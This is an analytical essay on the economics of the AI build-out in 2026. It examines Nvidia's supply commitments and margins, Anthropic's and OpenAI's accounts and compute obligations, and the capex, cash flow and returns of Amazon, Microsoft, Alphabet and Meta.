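The reported rise in Nvidia's supply-related commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion is correct. Nvidia's July commentary gives the first figure. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) and a Chinese transcript of the November call in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) both give the second. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to the company commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduces, and $119 billion in April 2026. They rose almost eightfold in the year to the $390 billion figure, while quarterly revenue doubled.

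정 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* that memory accounts for most of the $279 billion July total, under long-term contracts with Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and Micron. Of that total, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion after that.

If Nvidia could not use a tenth of the $390 billion of commitments and wrote it off in a single quarter, the $39 billion charge would reduce its gross margin on $130 billion of revenue from 71.5% to 41.5%. Writing off a quarter of the commitments would cost $97.5 billion, more than the quarter's entire gross profit. Revenue would also fall in a slump, which would reduce the margin further. Nvidia took a smaller charge in mid-2022, when writing off about $1.3 billion on $6.7 billion of revenue helped to reduce its gross margin from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter.

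Nvidia could end up with too much memory even if its sales did not collapse. If the $88 billion due in fiscal 2029 is all for memory, and memory makes up 63% of Nvidia's direct costs (Epoch AI's estimate for AI chip components across four designers), then at a margin of 72.5% that memory would go into products worth about $510 billion. Nvidia would have a surplus if revenue fell more than about 31% from the $740 billion forecast for fiscal 2028. But Nvidia has since added $111 billion of commitments. If half of that were also for memory due in fiscal 2029, Nvidia would need revenue of about $830 billion to use it all, and would have a surplus if revenue did not grow. Nvidia sells whole racks, so memory is probably less than 63% of its costs, which would raise the revenue it needs.

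Nvidia could lose much less than the purchase price of surplus memory. It might use the parts a year later, resell them or persuade suppliers to delay deliveries, and it has said in past filings that some supply agreements let it cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders. The loss would depend on the contracts, which are private, and on whether memory prices had fallen. Prices probably would have fallen, since the AI build-out is the main cause of the shortage, as Kress said. Nvidia would then be holding expensive parts, or paying above the market price for new ones, while customers were asking for discounts. It had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities in July. In the previous three months it had paid shareholders $26.0 billion, more than its free cash flow of $21.3 billion.

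### The case that the margins will last

Nvidia mainly argues that it sells a platform customers cannot easily replace. Its CUDA software, which programmers have used for years to write code for its chips, runs every major AI model, and the company says the same hardware can handle training, inference and whatever comes next. Jensen Huang, the co-founder who resigned as chief executive in November 2026, argued in August that the chips the labs and cloud companies are designing mostly do inference for a single service. He also said that many buyers, such as governments, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses, have neither the skills nor the desire to design their own.

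Nvidia's accounts partly support this. Data centre customers outside its hyperscale category bought $47 billion of equipment in the October 2026 quarter, 44% of data centre revenue, up from 41% in the July 2025 quarter. Custom chips are a weak threat in this market, but Nvidia attributes the category's growth partly to hyperscalers renting from AI clouds and, in October, to frontier labs building their own data centres. Both groups have chip projects, so the captive part of the market is smaller than 44%. Nvidia does not report software revenue or profit separately, so outsiders cannot see how much extra customers pay for CUDA.

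Nvidia sells more into each data centre because it designs whole systems. Huang said that the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity had risen from about $30 billion to about $60 billion in roughly five years. Nvidia's potential share of that rose from $18 billion to $40 billion, or from 60% to 67%. Its gross margin did not fall for long, although a rack contains many parts that it buys from others. The margin of a company that merely resold those parts would have fallen much further. This seems to be the strongest evidence in the accounts for a design advantage, though these are management's round figures and Nvidia does not report a margin for each product.

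Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, drawing partly on the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a procurement strategy that also helps Nvidia by in effect denying rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors. A competitor with an equally good chip cannot take many orders if it cannot get memory. Nvidia's accounts confirm the scale of the reservations, and Kress said they allowed her to forecast revenue a full year ahead. However, if memory and foundry space became plentiful, rivals could buy what they needed, and Nvidia would be left with the bill described above. The same article reports that Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he left.

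TSMC's position is easier to defend than Nvidia's. It has about 70% of the contract chipmaking market and makes the leading processors for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom's customers, so it gets much of the work whichever designer wins. A challenger would have to match its manufacturing processes and then spend tens of billions of dollars on factories before it had any customers. TSMC's gross margin rose by nearly six points between 2023 and 2025 while it was paying for new factories abroad, which suggests it could raise prices, fill its plants, or both. Its lead does not protect Nvidia, whose rivals use the same factories. TSMC itself is exposed to a fall in total orders.

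### Custom chips, rivals and large buyers

A 75% margin gives large customers a strong reason to make their own chips. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and Nvidia sells it for $100. A design partner with a 55% margin would sell an equivalent for about $56, saving the buyer $44. If the design programme cost $2 billion, it would pay for itself once the buyer had replaced about $4.5 billion of Nvidia purchases. Hyperscalers together spent $60 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter. The calculation assumes that the custom chip does as much work per unit of electricity as Nvidia's. If it does much less, a cloud company with a limited power supply would lose more in sales than it saved on chips.

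Morgan Stanley forecasts that custom chips will rise from 34% of newly added computing capacity in 2025 to 66% in 2028, with Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium contributing most, according to 李 in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*. The bank also expects the four largest hyperscalers' data centre capex to grow by about 60% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. If the custom share rises in a straight line and spending on chips follows capex, the hyperscalers' spending on chips from Nvidia and AMD would grow by about 29% in 2027 and then fall by about 15% in 2028. This calculation is rough because the forecast shares measure capacity rather than dollars, and Nvidia charges more per gigawatt with each generation. Still, the forecast is compatible with excellent results for Nvidia through 2027, followed by a decline in its largest market in 2028, the first year after the period covered by Nvidia's own forecast.

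Nvidia's accounts show no sign of this yet. Sales to hyperscalers doubled in the year to July 2026 and rose another 23% in the following quarter. That is weak evidence against the forecast, because the current quarter's sales depend on orders placed many months earlier, and because during a shortage a company may buy every Nvidia chip it can get while also building its own. Kress said that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. A cloud company's preference between Nvidia's chips and its own will become visible only when it can get as many of each as it wants.

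AMD uses the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia, so if scarcity alone explained Nvidia's margin, AMD should have been able to raise its prices similarly. But AMD's gross margin rose by only five points between 2022 and 2025, and in 2025 it was 21 points below Nvidia's. Part of the gap comes from AMD's lower-margin PC and console business and from accounting charges on past acquisitions, but the rest is hard to explain unless Nvidia's products or software have a real advantage. Because its margin is lower, AMD also has less room than Nvidia to cut prices, so it can grow only if customers will accept its software.

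Large buyers can ask for better terms as well as lower prices. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in October, compared with 59% in July 2025, and Kress expects the main frontier labs to account for about 15% this year. She said on the November call that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and allocates chips according to whether a buyer's site and funding are ready.

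A supplier can offer discounts that don't reduce its gross margin. In the July quarter, customers' average payment time rose from 45 days to 60 because Nvidia gave certain investment-grade customers longer terms on large orders. Cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion in the same quarter, partly because of these longer terms and partly because of higher tax payments. Nvidia also invests in customers and guarantees some of their obligations. A supplier with desperate buyers would have little need to offer easier credit. The longer terms may simply come with very large multi-quarter orders, but cash flow and payment times still matter as much as margins in judging Nvidia's pricing power.

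### How much of the margin is scarcity

Nvidia's accounts are of little help in distinguishing profit due to scarcity from profit due to a better product. The company does not publish how many systems it ships or their average price, and it does not report training and inference revenue separately, as Blackwood points out. An analyst therefore cannot tell from its results how much of last year's growth came from higher prices.

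There are clear signs of shortage outside the accounts. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but supply allowed only 70% growth. In November she reported that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, a generation introduced in 2022, were paying up to twice the original price. Old equipment normally gets cheaper, so this is strong evidence that some buyers are paying for availability.

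Nvidia's margin, however, has stayed close to 75% in most quarters since late 2023 in which it had no large write-down. If the company had been charging whatever the market would bear, its margin should have moved with the severity of the shortage. Nvidia seems instead to set prices from a longer-term view of what customers will tolerate, and to leave part of the scarcity profit to the companies that rent out its chips. If so, its prices have less far to fall when supply catches up. But all of these quarters come from the boom. Nvidia last had more chips than it could sell in 2022, before the boom, and its margin that year was below 60%.

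An analyst can at least work out what a given price cut would do. Starting from the October 2026 quarter, and keeping the number of systems and all costs the same:

| Price cut | Gross margin | Operating profit per $100 of current revenue | Fall in operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | $67 | |
| 10% | 72.0% | $57 | 15% |
| 20% | 68.5% | $47 | 30% |
| 30% | 64.0% | $37 | 45% |

Gross margin is an insensitive measure of pricing power when it is as high as Nvidia's. After a 20% price cut, Nvidia would still have a higher gross margin than Broadcom had in 2025, but it would need to sell about 36% more systems to make the same operating profit, even if its research and overhead costs did not rise. A small fall in the reported margin could therefore mean either that Nvidia is passing on the cost of memory dollar for dollar, which would leave its profit per system intact, or that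 competition has begun to take a large part of that profit. Unit prices would show which is happening, but Nvidia does not disclose them.

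## The accounts of frontier labs

A growing share of spending on Nvidia's chips comes from the frontier labs. Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed available. It published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November and listed its shares later that month. OpenAI, which was still raising private capital in November, publishes far less.

Estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026 range from 41% to 85%, mainly because analysts count different costs.

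### One lab, three margins

Rowan is an invented lab whose customers pay it $100 million a year. Of this, $40 million comes through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep a fifth, or $8 million. Rowan's compute costs $20 million for paying customers, $15 million for free users of its chatbot, and $45 million for training and other research. Staff and everything else cost $25 million.

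| $ million | Paying customers only | Free users and partners' shares added | Training added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute for paying customers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compute for free users | | 15 | 15 |
| Cloud partners' shares | | 8 | 8 |
| Compute for training and research | | | 45 |
| Margin | 80% | 57% | 12% |

Rowan has an operating loss of $13 million whichever margin it publishes. The 80% margin is what it earns on additional sales to paying customers. The 57% margin is closest to an ordinary company's gross margin because it covers the cost of the whole service. The 12% margin shows how much revenue is left after the lab pays for all its compute, but it is not a gross margin in the accounting sense because accountants record training as research spending.

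A lab can count the cost of serving free users as marketing, because some of them later subscribe. This is reasonable for a lab with few free users, but the choice matters much more for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Rowan's 57% margin also depends on how it records marketplace sales. If it counted only its share after the partners' cut, revenue would be $92 million, direct costs $35 million and the margin 62%, while gross profit would still be $57 million. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic records these sales gross, before the partners' cut. This choice greatly affects its reported sales, because marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Before the prospectus came out, *Anthropic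 Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Futurum Group, 2026) advised investors to use net revenue and a margin that includes every cost of the service.

### What the 85% measures

Kahn reported that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that gives a gross margin of 85%. SemiAnalysis analysts gave the same figure for Anthropic's margin on inference, according to 许's summary of their discussion, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. With training excluded, the corresponding figure in Rowan's table is 80%.

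Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, while its cost of revenue rose 135%. Working backwards gives a gross margin of only about 12% in the first half of 2025, and implies that about 91 cents of each extra dollar of revenue over the following year was gross profit.

The $2.4 billion probably leaves out most of what the cloud partners keep. If they keep a fifth of marketplace sales, as in Rowan's case, their share of Anthropic's first-half revenue would be about $1.6 billion. If the $2.4 billion included that share, only $0.8 billion would be left for compute. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill, whereas the reported estimate for serving customers was a little under a third. If Anthropic records the partners' shares elsewhere, counting them as a direct cost would reduce its gross margin from 85% to about 76%.

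The lower estimates use broader definitions of cost. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. It worked from compute data, so it probably deducted all of Anthropic's compute, including training. SemiAnalysis's 41% "compute margin" appears to do the same. In August, SemiAnalysis had estimated a margin above 80% on Anthropic's API (the pay-as-you-go service for developers) and about 65% overall, up from minus 94% in 2024, according to Huxiu's *我每月花5000元养AI，Anthropic拿走了80%毛利* (2026).

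A high margin on inference is weak evidence of a lasting advantage. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has some of the lowest prices in the industry, yet Huxiu puts the API margin on its flagship model at 70–80%. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, earned only 18.9%. DeepSeek's figure suggests that a lab with low prices can still have a high margin if its models are cheap to run.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
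|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Revenue left after all compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The revenue figures and the last two quarters' operating results come from the amendment, as reported by Rijo and Sacra. The first-quarter costs and results were calculated by subtraction from the half-year and nine-month totals. The adjusted results for the second and third quarters are revenue multiplied by the margins Nolan reported, 19% and 15%.

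In the second quarter Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, so compute took 48% of revenue. That spending includes training as well as serving customers, so the margin after the compute used for serving was at least about 52%. The same calculation gives at least 42% for the third quarter. Cloud partners' shares, customer support and any other direct costs would reduce these margins.

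The true margin was probably much higher. In the first half, the $2.4 billion cost of revenue equaled 27% of the compute bill. If serving customers accounted for the same share of the bill in the third quarter, the margin after subtracting that cost was about 84%. If it accounted for half, the margin was 71%.

The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic's compute bill grew by 78% and its revenue by only 47%. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, but it has not disclosed how much extra it pays for this. The bill would have needed to be $1.7 billion lower to keep the ratio at $2.08, so short-term compute explains the whole fall only if it costs about 50% more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Price reductions had a smaller effect. They lowered revenue by $600 million, and without them the ratio would have been $1.78.

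Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as data centres dedicated to it open under its Anthropic Direct programme. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, the news site TechCrunch considered the lower ratio more likely a temporary dip than a lasting problem. That may well be right, but the cheaper contracts run for years, so Anthropic would lose the freedom to cut its bill quickly if demand weakened.

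The adjusted results exclude stock-based pay and non-cash donations. In the third quarter these came to $1.1 billion and $2.0 billion, so an operating loss of $0.6 billion became an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. Adding back only the donations gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, similar to the second-quarter margin.

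Analysts at SemiAnalysis, speaking a few days before the amendment, admired Anthropic's 40% operating margin on additional revenue. This matches the second quarter, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but the operating result improved by less than 10% of that, even on the adjusted measure. The third quarter included an unusual amount of short-term compute, so it does not disprove the 40% margin, but it gives investors reason not to treat 40% as the normal rate.

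About $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments rather than from its operations, according to Sacra. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so does the right to those shares, and accountants record the increase as a loss, although the company pays no cash.

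Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months. By late October it had raised about $141 billion from investors since its founding and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). First-half capex was only $482 million, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The capex was small because other companies own the data centres and most of the chips, and Anthropic pays for their capital spending through rent. Anthropic now plans to buy or lease some of the chips itself, which will make its free cash flow and ROIC more sensitive to how long the chips last.

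### OpenAI's results

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total spending.

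Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, almost the same as OpenAI's in 2025, but its revenue was $33.2 billion, two and a half times OpenAI's. The periods differ, and 2026 was a much better year for selling AI, but the comparison still shows how much a lab's profit or loss depends on the revenue it gets from a given amount of spending. SemiAnalysis's analysts attributed OpenAI's weaker position partly to the cost of serving free users, which lowers its overall margin.

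Press reports in late 2026 put OpenAI's run-rate revenue near $50 billion and roughly flat. That is about $12.5 billion a quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17.0 billion in the third quarter. That revenue would more than cover OpenAI's 2025 costs, but OpenAI would lose money if its costs had grown by about half since then, which is plausible for a lab that has been adding compute.

Run-rate revenue needs careful interpretation even when the figure is accurate. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate was $80 billion at the end of October, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The run-rate is higher because sales were still growing. OpenAI's run-rate is flat, so it is closer to a forecast of next year's revenue if nothing changes. Comparing the two labs also requires knowing whether each counts marketplace sales before or after deducting the partner's share.

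A lab that spends more than it earns depends on investors, who were becoming more cautious. According to market reports cited in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), OpenAI had reduced the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

### Does each model pay for itself?

One defence of the labs' losses is that every model earns back its training cost, and a lab loses money only because it is already building a larger successor. Suppose a lab trains a model one year and sells it the next, and each model brings in one and a half times its training cost after the costs of sales and serving customers. Each of the first two successors costs three times as much to train as the model before it, and then the lab stops increasing its training budget.

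| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned by the current model | 0 | 150 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Cost of training the next model | 100 | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| Result | −100 | −150 | −450 | +450 |

Every model in the table earns more than it cost to train, yet the lab's losses grow until the fourth year. If a model earns *m* times its training cost and its successor costs *g* times as much to train, the lab makes a profit only when *m* is greater than *g*. Here *m* is 1.5, so the lab loses money while *g* is 3 and makes money when *g* falls to 1. On this view, a lab's business can be healthy while its losses grow.

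The usual reply is that a lab cannot stop training because customers move to better models. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This suggests that a model earns most of its revenue within about a year. It does not prove that customers would have left if Anthropic had released nothing new, since many may have just upgraded.

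If so, part of the training budget is a running cost, like a factory's spending on replacing worn-out machines. Suppose the lab in the table has revenue of $2,250 million in year 4 and a 60% margin before training, but must spend $900 million on a new model just to keep its revenue. Its sustainable margin is then 20%. If a rival's release cuts the model's selling life from twelve months to eight, and sales are even over the year, the model earns $900 million before training costs and the lab only breaks even.

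Labs do not publish the cost and revenue of each model, so outsiders can test the argument only on whole years. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025. In the last quarter, its revenue was about $2.0 billion, or just under 70 cents per dollar of compute, which implies that it spent another $3.0 billion on compute. That brings the total for the year to about $7.4 billion.

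In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its non-compute costs by about $17.5 billion. If 27% of compute went to serving customers in every quarter, serving them cost about $5 billion. That leaves roughly $12.5 billion to repay training, well above the entire 2025 compute bill. On this evidence, Anthropic has recovered the cost of the models it built in 2025.

The models Anthropic trained in early 2026 are harder to judge. Research took about $6.5 billion of compute in the first half, which brings the total with the 2025 bill to $13.9 billion, $1.4 billion more than was available. But those models are still on sale, so they will probably earn back the difference. Anthropic also made an operating profit in the second quarter while paying for their successors, so a lab can grow quickly without making a loss.

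Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year, and growth that fast would make almost any earlier investment look cheap. OpenAI is a better test of what happens when growth slows. If its annualized revenue is flat, its new models are maintaining existing revenue and adding little. Nearly all its training spending then counts as a running cost, and the prospect of a larger successor no longer justifies the loss.

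### Fixed compute commitments

Labs reserve much of their compute years ahead, often under contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they use it. These contracts secure scarce capacity at a lower price, but they make profit much more sensitive to revenue. A lab with revenue of $100 million, compute costs of $60 million and other costs of $30 million makes a profit of $10 million. If its revenue falls by a fifth, it still makes $2 million if it can cut its compute costs in proportion, but loses $10 million if those costs are fixed.

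Press reports in October and November gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The earliest total came from a leaked draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) showed that up to $150 billion of that total was still under negotiation.

| $ billion | Date (2026) | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 276 | 26 October | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
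| 475 | 26 October | Cloud capacity deals with the main partners |
| 630 | 27 October | Seven contracts for cloud capacity and equipment leases, 70% of it non-cancellable |
| Up to 750 | 21–26 October | Cloud deals and chip leases, including in the draft some deals not yet signed |
| About 800 | 27–28 October | Outside estimates of all the deals combined |
| 895.4 | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September and those signed since |

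The totals differ mostly in whether they include chip leases, optional capacity and the newest deals. The $895.4 billion figure is the broadest because it includes short-term commitments and leases that have not begun. Anthropic was also still signing contracts, and Rijo reported that its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion carries termination rights or conditions that apply before the arrangements take effect, according to 吕. The conditions include partners obtaining finance, facilities being ready and regulators giving approval. Without that part, the total is about $682 billion. Anthropic also warned that some partners depend on outside finance, so a credit squeeze could delay the capacity, reduce it or make it more expensive.

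The schedule of payments matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a cumulative $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, about three times the annualized third-quarter compute bill of $39 billion.

At the end of September Anthropic could draw on $146.6 billion, about twice the $69.8 billion it owes in the first year. It held $95.6 billion of this in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow the other $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, so Anthropic will have to pay most of what it owes from sales it has not yet agreed. To cover the first year's obligations at the third quarter's ratio of $1.72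 of revenue per dollar, it needs revenue of about $120 billion, 50% more than its October run-rate.

Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis argued that Anthropic could afford its commitments fairly easily. Its commitments of about $500 billion were about 6 times its run-rate revenue of $80 billion, whereas OpenAI once had commitments of $1.4 trillion, 70 times its run-rate revenue of $20 billion. He added that Anthropic can leave some of its contracts with cloud companies and SpaceX at short notice. The $895.4 billion of commitments in the later filing raises Anthropic's ratio to 11, which weakens his argument but still leaves Anthropic far better placed than OpenAI was then.

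Lenders have been more careful. Ontiveros himself said that nobody could finance a data centre on Anthropic's credit alone before it went public. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reported that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

If Anthropic's growth stopped, its $132 billion of cash and investments would run out around the middle of 2029. This assumes that revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $68 billion a year and other cash costs stay at about $18 billion. Anthropic would pay out about $20 billion more than it received in the first year, and the gap would then widen to about $67 billion a year. The Associated Press put the base offering in Anthropic's November flotation at about $81 billion. If all of that went to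 the company, the money would last until some time in 2030.

This test is harsh because it assumes that every commitment takes effect, that payments are spread evenly after the first year, and that Anthropic cannot resell capacity it doesn't need. Growth of even 30% a year would change the result greatly, taking revenue past $110 billion by the second year. But the calculation does show how the contracts have affected Anthropic's risk. The company could afford one year without growth, but several would use up the money it has raised.

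## The accounts and financing of the data centre builders

The payments Anthropic has promised are revenue that data centre owners expect to receive. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which all have large older businesses, do most of the building, and until 2025 they could comfortably pay for it out of their own cash.

### Capex and cash flow since 2023

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest 12 months |
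|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: capex | 48 | 78 | 128 | 211 |
| Amazon: operating cash flow | 85 | 116 | 140 | 168 |
| Amazon: free cash flow | 37 | 38 | 11 | −42 |
| Microsoft: capex | 35 | 56 | 83 | 116 |
| Microsoft: operating cash flow | 103 | 126 | 161 | 183 |
| Microsoft: free cash flow | 67 | 70 | 77 | 67 |
| Alphabet: capex | 32 | 53 | 91 | 160 |
| Alphabet: operating cash flow | 102 | 125 | 165 | 180 |
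| Alphabet: free cash flow | 69 | 73 | 73 | 20 |
| Meta: capex | 28 | 39 | 72 | 108 |
| Meta: operating cash flow | 71 | 91 | 116 | 133 |
| Meta: free cash flow | 43 | 52 | 44 | 25 |

The last column runs to September 2026, or to June for Microsoft. The other columns are calendar years, including for Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June.

Operating cash flow has grown every year at all four companies, but capex has grown much faster. Amazon's operating cash flow has doubled since 2023, while its capex has more than quadrupled. Amazon (2026) attributes the latest year's increase in capex mainly to AI.

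In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in.

Some of this was temporary. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% while its operating profit rose 30%. Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European fine and was building up stock of the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Without the fine, its free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion.

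Late deliveries and leasing also inflate Microsoft's surplus. Microsoft's capex was about $5 billion below plan because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. It also obtains equipment through finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases made with borrowed money. These don't count as capex in the cash flow statement. In the quarter to September 2025 Microsoft paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, but its total including finance leases was about $34.8 billion. If it had paid for everything in cash, its free cash flow would have been about $10 billion instead of $25.7 billion.

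### What the capex forecasts count

Published totals for 2026 spending range from about $720 billion to $957 billion. The lowest, $720–740 billion, is the sum of the four companies' own guidance, which Fitzgerald lists as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The definitions differ slightly, since Microsoft includes finance leases and Amazon counts only cash spending. Amazon's figure also includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

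Another spending total, of about $828 billion, covers five companies. If four of them spend in line with their guidance, that leaves about $100 billion for the fifth. TrendForce's total of $957 billion covers nine companies.

Morgan Stanley's $917 billion is harder to reconcile with the guidance. It covers the same four companies and only their data centres, so it ought to be the smallest figure. It probably includes buildings and equipment that other companies pay for and the hyperscalers rent. The bank's later forecasts, as 李 reports them, also suggest this. For 2028 it expects data centre capex of $1.64 trillion, operating cash flow of $1.23 trillion and new borrowing of only $90 billion. The remaining $320 billion must come from landlords, new shares, savings or some other source.

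None of the four has given a figure for its 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, and Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.47 trillion on its broader measure. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defends the spending by forecasting that the cloud division, AWS, will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That growth would raise AWS's annual revenue run-rate from $184 billion now to about $360 billion by late 2028.

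### Company-wide returns

ROIC can be calculated for Alphabet and Amazon in the same way as for TSMC, with invested capital equal to shareholders' equity plus borrowings minus cash and securities. The return on added capital divides the rise in after-tax operating profit by the capital the company has added. It is more useful to a shareholder assessing new data centres, because high returns on an old search engine can hide poor returns on new investment in a company's overall ROIC.

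| $ billion | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, 2025 | 129 | 80 |
| Tax rate used | 17% | 20% |
| After-tax operating profit, 2025 | 107 | 64 |
| Invested capital at the start of 2025 | 240 | 237 |
| ROIC, 2025 | 45% | 27% |
| Rise in yearly after-tax operating profit, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 23 | 20 |
| Capital added in the year to September 2026 | 132 | 131 |
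| Return on that added capital | 17% | 16% |
| Capital added in the year to September 2025 | 59 | 54 |
| Return on that added capital | 39% | 38% |

The rise in profit is the quarterly increase multiplied by four. It excludes one-off charges, mainly fines, a legal settlement and severance pay, which would otherwise have exaggerated the improvement. Capital added is capex minus depreciation. Depreciation for the latest year is estimated at $28 billion for Alphabet and $80 billion for Amazon. Amazon's capital excludes rented warehouses, so its ROIC is somewhat overstated.

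The return on added capital more than doubles if the calculation uses the previous year's investment. The lower figures understate the return because equipment delivered in September 2026 contributed almost nothing to that quarter's profit. The higher figures overstate it because some of the equipment bought during 2026 was already earning. Both are above a 10% cost of capital, but neither isolates the return on AI.

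### Why these returns do not isolate AI

A half-finished data centre counts as invested capital but has no customers, which lowers a company's measured return while it is building quickly. The return should recover if customers are waiting. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

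Late depreciation has the opposite effect and makes current returns look better.

| Depreciation, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 depreciation as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 49 | 53 | 66 | 51% |
| Microsoft | 17 | 25 | 44 | 53% |
| Alphabet | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23% |
| Meta | 11 | 15 | 19 | 26% |

Microsoft's figures are the sum of the quarterly values in OpenCapital's *Depreciation Amortization And Other*. They include other charges and depreciation on leased equipment, so Microsoft's percentage is not comparable with the others.

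Alphabet discloses enough detail to estimate how much its depreciation will rise. About 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If all $51.4 billion of the quarter's capex followed that split and the data centres lasted 25 years on average, it would add about $6.3 billion to yearly depreciation. Four such quarters would add about $25 billion to the current rate of about $33 billion a year. Alphabet's yearly profit before depreciation would then have to rise by about $25 billion for its operating profit to stay the same.

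*Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026) reports that Meta's operating margin fell from 43% to 31% in the second quarter of 2026, and that its finance chief cited higher depreciation, data centre running costs and payments to outside clouds. These costs arrived before new revenue. Lair also notes that Microsoft has lengthened the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which reduces yearly depreciation but saves no cash. The assumed life of chips affects depreciation far more, because chips make up most of the cost.

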